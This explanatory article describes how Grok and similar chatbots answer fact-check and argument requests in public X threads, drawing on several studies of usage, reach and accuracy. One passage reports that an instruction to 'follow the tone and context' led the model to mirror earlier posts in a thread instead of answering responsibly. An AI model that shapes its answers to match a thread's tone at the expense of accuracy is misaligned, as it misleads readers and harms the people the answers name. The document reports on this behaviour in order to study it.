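# Chatbots that answer in public social media threads

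## How a chatbot comes to answer in a public thread

On X (formerly Twitter), a user who doubts a post can ask a chatbot about it by mentioning @grok in a reply. An automated account soon posts an answer underneath. The chatbot, Grok, is a large language model, a program that learned patterns from a vast body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A public reply is an answer that a chatbot posts in a thread anyone can read.

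Most chatbots on social platforms still work in private. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, give Meta AI on Instagram as an example and treat X as structurally different because a chatbot's answer there becomes part of the conversation. Grok is the best-documented of the chatbots that answer in public. Others include AskPerplexity, an account on X run by the AI search company Perplexity, and a chatbot account that Meta has been testing on its network Threads since May 2026.

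A chatbot that answers in a public thread differs from an ordinary chatbot mostly in who reads the answer. In a private chat, only the person who asked reads it, but in a thread the same few sentences also reach whoever wrote the disputed post, passers-by, and sometimes a person named in the answer.

### From the tag to the reply

In an invented example, Anna posts, "Councillor Dahl voted to close the town library, and now she is collecting money to save it." Ben replies, "@grok is this true?" Dahl had in fact proposed an amendment to keep the library open, but it failed, and she then voted for a budget that included the closure.

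When Ben tags a chatbot about Anna's post, Ben is the summoner, Anna is the target poster and her post is the target post. The target post may open the thread or appear later in it. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs each exchange as a chain of up to four posts: the one that started the conversation, the target post, the summoner's request and Grok's reply. A summoner can also start a thread by tagging the chatbot, in which case there is no target post.

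Requests tend to be very short. Examples collected by Bobek and colleagues include "Is this true?", "Explain this post" and "Who is right?". None of these can be understood without the posts above it, so the system has to give the model material from the thread along with the question. The person asking also needs a public account. Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026) advises users whose tags get no response to try again from one, or to use the private Grok page.

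The thread alone doesn't establish how Dahl voted. According to X's help page on Grok, the software can search public X posts and the web, and it automatically determines whether to do so. A search might return council minutes, a local newspaper story, or other users' posts about the quarrel, which vary widely in reliability. Otherwise, the model has to answer from the thread and its training. Search results exclude posts from protected accounts, which only approved followers can see.

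The model first receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. Ben does not write these instructions, and they do not appear in the thread. They can set an answer's tone, its length, or the model's attitude to its sources. When the company first published its prompts, the one for tagged replies included the sentence "You are extremely skeptical", according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

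A single line of this kind can change how the model uses the rest of the material. In July 2025 the @grok account posted a statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, about an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user. According to the statement, that instruction had caused the model to prioritize matching earlier posts in the thread over answering responsibly. The thread can therefore shape the manner and substance of the answer, as well as clarify what "this" refers to, and the owner's wording affects how strongly it shapes the answer.

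The owner still shares prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub, where SpaceXAI, as the company then called itself, listed one collection for both the private chat assistant and the @grok account. Outsiders can therefore read much of the text given to the model, though perhaps not all of it. In July 2025, Willison noticed that a line the company had acknowledged using was missing from the published history, and he criticized the company for updating the collection by hand. The published text is good evidence of the model's instructions at a given time, but not proof.

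The model then writes its answer from everything it has received. Several people have influenced that answer. The owner wrote the standing instructions, Anna made the claim, Ben asked the question and chose when to ask it, and strangers wrote the pages that the search returned.

The @grok account posts the text beneath Ben's request. Anna has not agreed to this and has had no chance to tell the model what she meant. The exchange can continue from there, though on the first day it was unclear whether users had to tag Grok again. Grok's replies stated that they did not, but the German technology site heise got no answer when it tried continuing without a tag, as it reported in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* (March 2025).

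A public reply can also disappear. Mei and colleagues rechecked the replies in their sample after 48 hours and found some of them gone. They checked a number of these by hand, and in most cases the summoner's request was gone too.

X warns on its help page that Grok may "confidently provide factually incorrect information" or miss context, and encourages users to verify what they read. The advice is sensible for Ben, who went looking for an answer, but a stranger scrolling past the thread may never have opened the help page.

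### What the five parties want from it

It can be hard to tell what the summoner wants. Ben may want to know how Dahl voted. He may already be sure that Anna is wrong and want support, or he may want to correct her without having the argument himself. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) starts from the observation that people who correct others in public often meet hostility. Tagging Grok lets a summoner leave the correction to an account with no person behind it to insult.

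All three versions of Ben could type the same four words. Mei and colleagues met this ambiguity when they sorted exchanges by the role Grok played in them. One role, Oracle, covers plain requests for information, and another, Advocate, covers requests for support in a dispute. Telling the two apart was a common source of disagreement among the researchers, even though they had the surrounding posts and time to think.

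Anna, the target poster, did not ask for anything. She probably wants a fair reading of her words and a reply that begins by saying Dahl did vote for the closure. If she made an honest mistake, she might accept a correction more easily in private than under her own post, where her followers would see it.

The thread's other readers are typically few, Bobek and colleagues found. They need a reply that is accurate and makes sense on its own, since many will not have read the whole thread. Some will side with Anna, some with Ben, and others will have no view and want the matter decided. Mei and colleagues call Grok a Truth Arbiter when it settles a question that several users contest. In that role, Grok is no longer really serving the summoner, or at least not the summoner alone.

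Councillor Dahl is a third person, meaning someone whom a public reply names or depicts but who did not summon the chatbot. She may not use X at all. She wants the amendment mentioned, preferably first, and she has more to lose than anyone else in the thread if the model confuses her with another councillor. Third persons need not be politicians. The requests that Bobek and colleagues collected include "Who is in this picture?" and a request to make the person in a photograph "bald and obese".

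The chatbot's owner is absent from the thread but has its own aims. On the help page, X promises wit and "a rebellious streak", and lists engaging responses and political balance among the purposes of training. These aims can conflict, since a joke at Anna's expense may engage many readers but look balanced to few. The owner also sells subscriptions, and public answers advertise the chatbot. Landymore, in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*, adds a political motive, which is that public answers let Musk, who controls both X and Grok's owner, set the record in line with his personal beliefs. This is a journalist's reading of Musk's intentions and doesn't establish what the replies contain.

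Accurate replies could still differ in these ways. "Dahl voted for the budget that closed the library, after her attempt to exempt it failed" and "Dahl tried to save the library, but later voted for the budget that closed it" are both true, but Anna would prefer the first and Dahl the second. The choice is even harder if the reply must also give a verdict of true, false or mixed, because Anna's claim is literally correct but leaves out what matters most to Dahl.

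### Why the reply cannot fit each reader

Chatbot companies' standard way of dealing with users who want different things is to personalize answers to each user's own preferences or views. X says that, with the user's permission (a setting the user can switch off), it draws on the user's profile, posts, interests and earlier exchanges with Grok to produce answers "tailored just for you".

X also lets users ask the chatbot the same question privately. Mei and colleagues describe a button at the top right of each post that opens a chat about the post on the user's own screen. Suppose Anna and Ben both press it. Anna's answer might begin with the vote and Ben's with the amendment, and one might be longer or gentler than the other. Neither sees the other's answer. If Ben's answer misses the point, he can say so and get another. If it contains an error about Dahl, nobody else encounters the error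 unless Ben repeats it.

A chatbot can give people who disagree different accounts of the same event in private chats, but not in a public thread, where everyone reads the same text. It is debatable whether giving them different accounts is good.

The system could technically tailor that text to Ben, who is asking, and X's description of personalization does not distinguish tagged replies from private chats. But Anna, Dahl and strangers would also see the answer. If it were shaped by Ben's interests, it would serve them less well, and most of them could not tell that it had been written with him in mind.

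Software could also show each reader a different version of the reply, but this would solve the problem only by ending the shared conversation. If Anna wrote "that's unfair" beneath the reply, other users couldn't tell which version she had read.

Grok's public replies also differ from the posts of the bots that were on social media long before it. Mei and colleagues recount research that ties those bots to misinformation and to fears of interference in elections. The operator of such a bot decides what it posts and when. Some bots pose as people, and the disguise can work well. In a simulated social network that Mei and colleagues cite, participants correctly identified language models only about 42% of the time. Grok, by contrast, answers under its own name, and a person chooses which post it answers and when.

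This makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result. When a bot posts something false without being asked, the complaint goes to whoever operates it. If the reply to Ben is unfair to Anna, the cause may be the owner's instructions, the wording of Ben's question, or a bad page in the search results. Anna can see only Ben's question.

### Who has been able to summon Grok

Musk's company xAI built the chatbot Grok and has since changed its name more than once. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, and in March 2026 Landymore described the purchase as recent. By August 2026 the GitHub page used the name SpaceXAI, and by October the company signed its announcements as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The name "xAI" in older sources refers to the same business.

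The company first released Grok in November 2023 to a limited group of paying X subscribers. For the next sixteen months, people talked to it only in private. Free users gained access in December 2024, with a limit of ten messages every two hours, according to TechRadar's *How to (briefly) chat with Grok on X for free*.

X introduced tagging Grok in threads on 7 March 2025. Musk wrote that day that "Ask @grok is now live," in a post that Kocpc (2025) reproduced along with one of the first requests, "@grok is this true?" Sources differ on how soon everyone could use the feature. heise described it that day as open to X users with few restrictions, but Mei and colleagues write that it became available to all users in early August 2025, with tighter limits for those who did not pay.

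On 9 January 2026, the company limited creating and editing images through Grok on X to paying users, after the outcry over sexualized pictures described in Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). It restricted text replies on 12 March. Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) reports that free users who tagged Grok in a thread then received a message saying that the feature was only for Premium and Premium+ subscribers. Premium cost about $8 a month at the time. The private Grok tab and the website stayed open to everyone, within limits.

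In October 2026 the company replaced these plans for new customers. The free plan in SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) includes limited daily access to Grok, and the cheapest paid plan again costs $8 a month. The announcement does not cover tagging in threads, so it is unclear whether free users can summon Grok there again.

Under the March 2026 rule, Ben has to pay to ask his question, but the answer can be about Anna whether or not she pays. If she has a free account and thinks the reply is unfair, she can object in her own words, but she can't tag Grok to ask about the vote from her side. She can ask in the private tab, but nobody else in the thread will see the answer.

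## What people ask Grok in public and how many others read the answer

Two research teams collected large samples of Grok's public replies during 2025, before X limited tagging to paying users. They recorded what people asked for and found that most answers got very few views.

### Questions, checks and quarrels

Bobek and colleagues studied the nearly twelve weeks from the feature's launch to 28 May 2025. They searched X minute by minute for posts by the @grok account and matched each reply to the request behind it, yielding 169,137 complete exchanges. Just under half of the requests were in English. A language model, Google's Gemma 3, assigned each request a single purpose, and two research assistants labeled 500 of them by hand as a check. The model matched their labels reasonably well, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

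The largest group of requests, 36.6%, was for information, such as where a surname comes from or what a movie is about. Another 17.8% were requests to verify something. Debate made up 12.5%, such as whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. Jokes and other humor accounted for 9.9%, and 4.4% were requests for help with a particular post or video, usually to explain, summarize or translate it. Harassment made up 0.4%, though a request for an insulting picture could count as either harassment or image generation, and the model had to assign it to one category. Most of the rest was small talk, image requests and miscellaneous requests.

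In this sample, 79.8% of requests tagged Grok in replies within existing threads, typically about five hours after the thread began. Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to answer.

About 77% of the users in the sample appear in it only once, and Bobek and colleagues conclude that many people try Grok but few use it intensively. The sample is weak evidence that few people use Grok intensively, because it contains only about 2,000 exchanges a day, while Grok was posting over 300,000 replies a day by the autumn. Even if Grok posted only a tenth as many in the spring, the sample included about one reply in fifteen, so someone who tagged Grok every week could easily appear in it only once.

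Mei and colleagues started later, on 15 August 2025, and collected up to 500 exchanges a day until 17 November, sampling each hour of the day in proportion to Grok's traffic. Their final sample had 41,735 exchanges, all in English. Their categories differ from the earlier ones, and an exchange can belong to several, but searches for information (51%) and fact-checks (21.7%) again ranked first and second. In 18.9% of exchanges, the user wanted support for an argument.

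About 6% of these requests started a thread, compared with 20% in the spring. People may have been more likely to start threads when they were trying out a new feature, though the restriction to English could also explain some of the difference.

Mei and colleagues also counted every post that mentioned @grok, in any language, and every reply from the account. They found an average of 23,194 mentions and 13,088 replies per hour, and reported an answer rate of 62%. (Dividing average replies by average mentions gives 56%, so the published figure is presumably an average of hourly ratios.) By either figure, more than a third of mentions got no answer. Some of these were probably not requests, since people also write "@grok" when talking about Grok. Free users also had tighter limits than paying ones.

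In the last week of August, the team observed more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok, compared with roughly 3.9 million in an average week. The surge may have come from a promotional video that the @grok account posted on 27 August, which got 78 million views.

Public use continued into 2026. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) collected 2,039,067 conversations from 19 February to 27 March, ending two weeks after the paywall for text replies began. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of them, or about 2.5%, so by then the public chatbot almost always replied with text alone. The number of conversations collected is a poor measure of total demand, because the researchers capped collection at roughly 60,000 a day.

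### The ten roles

Mei and colleagues classified exchanges by what the user seemed to expect from Grok and what the exchange did in the surrounding thread, so that they could separate idle curiosity from questions meant to help win an argument. Two of the researchers read 1,002 exchanges in context and identified ten roles. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then assigned one role to each of the 41,735 exchanges. On a test set, it agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

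| Role | Share | A typical exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.6% | A user asks which song is playing in a video |
| Advocate | 19.4% | A user in an argument asks Grok to confirm a point |
| Adversary | 12.2% | Grok contradicts a user, who argues back |
| Truth Arbiter | 11.2% | A user asks whether a disputed claim or picture is real |
| Creative Partner | 7.4% | A user asks for a reply to a politician in the style of Donald Trump |
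| Platform Guardian | 5.3% | A user praises Grok for correcting a conspiracy theory |
| Stooge | 5.0% | A user accuses Grok of taking orders from Musk |
| Platform Insider | 3.0% | A user asks whether X has banned a certain word |
| Research Subject | 1.4% | A user asks Grok whether it is conscious |
| Advisor | 0.6% | A user asks whether it is okay to date a co-worker |

The Truth Arbiter, Advocate and Adversary roles all involve contested claims, and together they make up 42.8% of the exchanges. Mei and colleagues compared these roles with earlier research on chatbots, most of it about private use, where people mainly want help with writing, learning or finding information. Requests to settle or win a dispute are much less common in private use. The studies used different methods, so the comparison can't give an exact ratio, but the direction of the difference is plausible because a private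 chat has no opponent in it.

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 182,707 threads from March to October 2025, found users treating Grok as a Truth Arbiter. When a rumor spread that Donald Trump had died in office, they asked Grok whether it was true. Users also asked it to settle political disputes, including some that no fact could settle. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates it would choose on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge".

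Requests for Grok to act as an Advocate often begin with phrases like "am I not right that", and some users build a case over several turns. One asked Grok to explain "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why it was relevant to the people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Another kept asking for lists of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten names at a time, as a performance for the rest of the thread. Arguing this way may have a social benefit, since Caramancion found that corrections made through Grok draw markedly different reactions from those people make directly. This finding is an association, and Caramancion does not claim that users summon Grok to shield themselves.

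Grok becomes an Adversary when it disagrees with someone. That person may be the summoner, who expected support, or another user Grok has just sided against. If Anna answered the reply about Councillor Dahl with "that's unfair" and Grok defended what it had written, their exchange would count as this role, but Ben's original question would not. Some of these arguments begin because Grok has missed recent news, and it may then look up newer sources. A few users want a civil debate with a well-informed opponent.

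The 42.8% therefore includes both quarrels between users and quarrels between a user and Grok, so it is not the share of exchanges in which Grok steps into a human dispute.

Mei and colleagues had expected Advisor to have more than its tiny share, because advice is among the most common uses of private chatbots. They suggest that people are less willing to seek advice in front of others. Personal advice may well be rare in public, but when the researchers sorted the same exchanges by type of request, 12.8% asked for an opinion, a recommendation or a prediction. Each exchange could have only one role, so many of these must have been counted under other roles.

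The kind of exchange also varied with who was asking. Among users whose profiles placed them in political conflicts over identity, 31.4% of exchanges cast Grok as an Advocate. Among those with profiles about AI and ethics, 11.4% did, and a third of their exchanges were creative.

### Does Grok flatter the person who asks?

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. Mei and colleagues report little sycophancy in Grok's public replies, even though many of the people who summon it want an ally. Grok frequently defended its answers against objections, with phrases like "I stand by the facts", and it apologized and changed its position when it recognized a mistake, such as reliance on a biased source.

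This observation comes from reading exchanges, and the team did not measure a rate. To do so, they would need to know in each case whether the user was wrong and whether Grok agreed anyway. The Advocate share can't be used to estimate the rate, since it reflects what users wanted and not how often Grok complied. The finding does fit the setting, though, because an answer in a thread that pleases one side will often annoy the other, which can reply.

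### Who sees the reply

The typical public reply from Grok gets few views. In the spring sample, the median reply got 44 impressions (views) and no likes, replies or reposts. Mei and colleagues found a median of 20 views after 48 hours. Three quarters of the replies had no likes, and 57% had no replies.

Even 20 may overstate the number of people, because the same person can count more than once. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees a post anywhere on the site adds a view, and someone who reads it on a computer and again on a phone adds two. Ben may add several views to his own reply by checking back to see whether Grok has answered him.

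The posts that began these threads had a median of 39,304 views, almost two thousand times as many. The difference is real, but it overstates how popular the typical thread is, because Mei and colleagues sampled replies rather than threads. A famous post under which fifty people tagged Grok was therefore fifty times as likely to enter the sample as an obscure post with one tag.

The contrast could also arise without readers avoiding Grok. Replies of any kind reach fewer people than the post at the top, and Grok's arrive a median of 7.8 hours after the thread began, when most of the attention has probably passed. Half of the people who summon Grok also have 184 followers or fewer.

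Migliarini and colleagues made a fairer comparison by setting Grok's replies against human replies in the same thread, leaving out the opening post. Grok's received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. The small difference in likes suggests that Grok's low reach comes mostly from its position in the thread and only a little from its being a chatbot. The larger gap in replies could mean that people see less point in answering a machine, or that a factual answer leaves less to add.

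Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes in the dataset from Migliarini and colleagues and 0.78 in the one from Mei and colleagues, a fifty-fold difference for the same account in overlapping months. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their way of collecting threads may favor busy or controversial ones. Mei and colleagues designed their sample to follow Grok's traffic through the day, so their figures are the better guide to an ordinary reply.

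Bobek and colleagues infer from the low numbers that Grok may work "more as a private resource" for the person asking. That goes a little too far. If ten of the twenty views on Ben's reply come from people who know Anna or Councillor Dahl, it could matter a good deal to either of them.

### A week of views

A small audience per reply can still add up, because Grok posts so many. The figures from Mei and colleagues allow a rough estimate for the autumn of 2025:

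- 13,088 replies an hour × 168 hours = about 2.2 million replies a week
- 2.2 million replies × 147 views, the mean at 48 hours = about 320 million views a week

This calculation uses the mean because multiplying the median by the number of replies would not give the total. The mean is seven times the median because a minority of replies get far more views than the rest. Half of the replies, about 1.1 million a week, had at most 20 views each, which adds up to no more than 22 million views, or 7% of the total.

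Hardly anybody sees most of Grok's replies, and nearly all views go to the more popular ones. An error may therefore reach almost nobody or thousands of people, and the system cannot tell from the request which will happen.

Grok's 320 million weekly views are substantial but not enormous for X. The platform has about 550 million monthly users and 350 million posts a day, according to figures Social Media Today took from SpaceX's May 2026 stock-market filing. Spread evenly, the views would come to less than one per user each week. Grok's replies, about 314,000 a day, would be roughly one in every 1,100 posts.

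The estimate is rough because it applies a mean of 147 views, taken from English replies only, to an hourly count that covers all languages. English replies alone, at 8,499 an hour, would give about 210 million views a week. The remaining 110 million depends on the assumption that replies in other languages, such as Spanish or Japanese, get as many views on average. The mean is also sensitive to outliers. It is based on 35,375 replies, so one more reply with five million views would have nearly doubled it.

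The view count leaves out views after 48 hours, views by people who are not logged in, and views of the reply embedded on another website. It also leaves out views of screenshots, even if more people see the screenshot than the original. Mei and colleagues observed that users also quote Grok's earlier answers in new arguments instead of summoning it again. People who read the quotation may never have seen the original reply.

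Deleted replies also leave a gap in the data. After 48 hours, the team could retrieve only 85% of the replies in its sample, and the sum counts the missing 15% as if they had received an average number of views. The true total is lower if people mostly delete exchanges that nobody noticed, but if they delete the ones that caused trouble, some of the most widely seen replies may be missing.

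## Fact-checks on request and how often they are right

"@grok is this true?" was the most common message people sent Grok in its first six months of answering in threads, according to the news site Indicator. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured a median wait of 59 seconds for an answer in January and February 2026.

Researchers collected 47,899 requests, a random tenth of the replies in which users tagged Grok with "is this true" or one of three similar phrases. A language model classified 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical (for example, a jibe at the person whose post was in question) or as containing no question. Among the requests that Grok answered, 89.8% were about whether a stated fact was true, 5% about whether a picture or video was authentic, and 4.6% about whether someone had really said the quoted words.

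Free users could still summon Grok during those two months. X introduced the paywall in March but has apparently relaxed it since, because Wack and Warren wrote in October that only paying subscribers get replies when demand is high.

### Who asks, and about whose posts

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of these requests. It covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. In a revised version from September 2026, the total is 1,555,275. Most of the requests concerned politics, economics and current events.

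Fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots, much less than the 21.7% that Mei and colleagues found for Grok that autumn. They probably used a broader definition, since they could also count arguments that included a request for a fact-check.

Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and for Perplexity it was the other way round. Both chatbots answer on X, so the makeup of the platform's users can't explain the difference by itself. Renault and colleagues see the difference as a sign that attitudes to particular AI models are starting to divide along party lines.

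Users of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats. Both chatbots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Earlier studies that relied on professional fact-checkers or ordinary people's ratings found the same pattern, so it may not be due to political bias in the models. The result covers only posts that somebody chose to question, so it doesn't measure how accurate Republicans' posts are in general.

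### When two chatbots judge the same post

On posts where users asked both Grok and Perplexity for a fact-check, the two chatbots gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

The two chatbots gave the same verdict in 52.6% of cases. Two raters choosing at random among the three possible verdicts (true, uncertain and false) would match a third of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one chatbot answered true and the other false, and in the remaining 33.8% only one gave a definite verdict. If every match was on a definite verdict, the chatbots contradicted each other in about one in five of the cases where both gave one (13.6 out of 66.2). If some of the matches were two uncertain verdicts, the proportion is higher.

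Agreement was much higher in a newer comparison. Wack and Warren gave one of Perplexity's models the text of posts that Grok had already judged and asked it whether each post's central claim was accurate. The model's answers matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" verdicts.

Much of this apparent improvement may come from how the posts were counted, because these rates leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and the posts that Perplexity could not settle. The two models contradicted each other on 64 of the remaining 355 posts, or 18%.

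Grok also sometimes contradicts itself. In the sample from early 2026, it called 233 posts true for one user and false for another. At most 4,530 posts received more than one definite verdict, so at least 5% of those posts received contradictory ones.

Two chatbots can also agree and both be wrong. When a false claim spread in June 2025 that China had flown military aid to Iran, the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both confirmed it, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems, because chatbots that search the same web can find the same bad pages.

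### Grok against professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues also asked professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts. Their February 2026 summary reports results for 100 posts. The revised version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, adds Lin and Pennycook as authors and covers 188 posts, each rated by three hired fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report its main figures.

| Version | Who is compared | Posts | Agreement |
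|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Grok's account on X and a fact-checker | 100 | 54.5% |
| February 2026 | Perplexity's account on X and a fact-checker | 100 | 57.7% |
| February 2026 | Two fact-checkers | 100 | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | Grok-3 and a fact-checker | 188 | 57.9% |
| September 2026 | Two fact-checkers | 188 | 59.3% |

In the February version, both accounts agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. In the September version, the gap for Grok was only 1.4 percentage points.

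This doesn't show that the public account improved. The February figure is for the @grok account, and the summary does not name the model behind it. Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok on the posts through its API, which lets software query a model directly. These versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the account did, and not significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The September figure is for Grok-3, but Wack and Warren don't make clear whether those verdicts came from the account or the API. The account has to reply briefly, within a thread, and under its own standing instructions, any of which could make it less accurate.

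Professional fact-checkers agree only about 60% of the time, but they can agree about all the facts and still choose different labels. One fact-checker might rate Anna's post about Councillor Dahl true because Dahl did vote for the budget, and another might choose the middle category because the post leaves out her attempt to save the library.

Some evidence suggests that much of the disagreement between fact-checkers comes from the middle category. Wack and Warren had two people read 100 of Grok's replies and record whether each one called the claim true, false or mixed, or declined to give a verdict. The two agreed on 84% of all the replies, but on 99% of those that both had labeled true or false. They were classifying replies rather than checking posts, but fact-checkers face the same choice between a definite label and a middle one.

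It would be a mistake to treat 59.3% as the highest score that a chatbot could reach. Suppose that at least two of the three fact-checkers agreed on every post. To produce an average agreement of 59.3%, all three must have agreed on about 39% of the posts, and two of them on the other 61%. A chatbot that always sided with the majority would do much better than a typical fact-checker:

- Two fact-checkers: 39% + (61% × 1/3) = about 59%
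- The chatbot and a fact-checker: 39% + (61% × 2/3) = about 80%

If the three fact-checkers sometimes chose three different labels, the maximum is somewhat lower, but it can't fall below about 73%. Grok-3 therefore matched a fact-checker about as often as a second fact-checker would, but it could still improve a good deal.

Agreement of 57.9% also doesn't mean that Grok was right 57.9% of the time. The calculation treats a disagreement over how to label an exaggeration the same as one over whether a fake video is real. The overall rates could look the same even if fact-checkers disagreed with one another mostly about labels, while Grok's disagreements with them were more often about whether something was fake.

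Readers often get little evidence they can use to check a verdict themselves. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

### Breaking news

Grok's verdicts are least reliable when an event is still unfolding and few trustworthy accounts of it exist. The best-documented case is the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, by DFRLab, a group that investigates online disinformation, examined the war's first days using about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. A language model classified nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

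DFRLab did not grade all 130,000 posts, so its study gives no overall error rate. Its evidence on accuracy comes from a few disputed posts that many users asked Grok the same question about.

An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. He tagged Grok himself, and it contradicted him, but people kept asking. Users tagged Grok 353 times under the video, and it replied 312 times.

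The answers varied widely, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that the airport was damaged, while others said a Houthi missile attack in May had damaged it. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also reported that the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

At first, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Then a Community Note appeared under the post. X's users write Community Notes to add context, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The earliest screenshot showing the note is from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few replies still called the footage real.

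Most of the early answers did not confirm the video, so someone who read all of them might have reached the right conclusion, but people in a thread may see only one or two. At a 31% error rate, a busy thread will also almost certainly contain an answer that supports the false claim, so anyone who wants a screenshot of Grok saying that the airport is in ruins can probably find one. If ten people ask and each answer has an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 98%.

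Grok called a second fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, authentic based on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate about strikes taking place but did not establish that the video showed one.

Grok did better with a claim that an Iranian general, Esmail Qaani, was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab checked more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that it consistently said it could not verify the claim. No footage was involved, and Grok could give a sensible answer without deciding whether the claim was true.

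### Before and after the fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, began a more systematic test in February 2026. Before publishing each fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models. They asked again after publication to see whether the article had changed the answers.

Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 of them from before publication. Grok was involved in 23 of those 33, and ChatGPT in nine. In 20 of Grok's 23 cases, the mistake was about a picture or video. For example, Grok mistook an AI-generated image of burning ambulances for a real scene from an arson attack on a Jewish charity in London, and it identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

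Grok's answers often improved after Full Fact published a fact-check. For example, it later gave the right answer about the ambulances and referred to Full Fact's article. In another case, it corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

These results don't give an error rate either, because Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked. It also chose claims that it was about to fact-check, most of which were false or misleading. Ordinary requests on X involve a different mix of claims, and Grok judges about half of the posts it is asked about to be true.

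Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. OpenAI objected that the API differs from what ordinary users get, and that some prompts contained links to posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. A model that can't open a link has to guess what is in the picture. X did not respond, but both of OpenAI's points could apply to Grok 4, which Full Fact also tested through the API.

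The public account may have access to the picture but do worse in other ways, as it did in the comparison by Renault and colleagues. Full Fact's test could therefore make the account look worse or better than it is.

Both investigations suggest that Grok depends on people having already checked the claims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a related result for 15 other models, which were better at predicting the fact-checking site PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims when researchers gave them selected evidence. Little evidence of that kind exists in the first hours of a news event.

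Grok made similar errors in 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok missed some manipulated material during that year's war in the Middle East but correctly identified other fakes and cited professional fact-checkers. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists errors that Grok stated confidently about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran, and notes that even X's head of product has publicly corrected it. Mantzarlis advises against relying on Grok for a single answer about fast-moving news, but accepts that it may be right more often than wrong overall.

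Chatbots can also do well with recent falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports "surprisingly" good results from chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, all less than a year old. NewsGuard, which helped write the questions, had already fact-checked these narratives, so other debunkings were probably online too.

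Only about one in twenty requests is about whether a picture or video is authentic, so Grok's failures with war footage are a poor guide to how well it handles ordinary requests. The failures still matter because requests about pictures and videos can cluster under a few posts with millions of views.

### A different question about the same post

A chatbot's verdict also depends on exactly what the user asks. In an early example from India, Padmaja Joshi, an editor at the news channel TV9, compared education in the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu in a post on 11 March 2025. Joshi used figures from the Annual Status of Education Report, a survey of children aged 3 to 16 in rural India. The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* covered the dispute in the replies.

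1. A user tagged Grok, which endorsed the post with the words "no agenda, just numbers talking". Joshi then posted a screenshot of this exchange in answer to critics.
2. Another user asked Perplexity, which also found the claim true.
3. A third user put a different question to Perplexity about the same post and got a different answer.
4. A fourth gave Perplexity a more detailed prompt, and the answer explained why a direct comparison of the two states from this survey might be misleading.

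Grok's answer did not change in this dispute, because only the questions to Perplexity were reworded. But any chatbot that answers in public faces the same difficulty.

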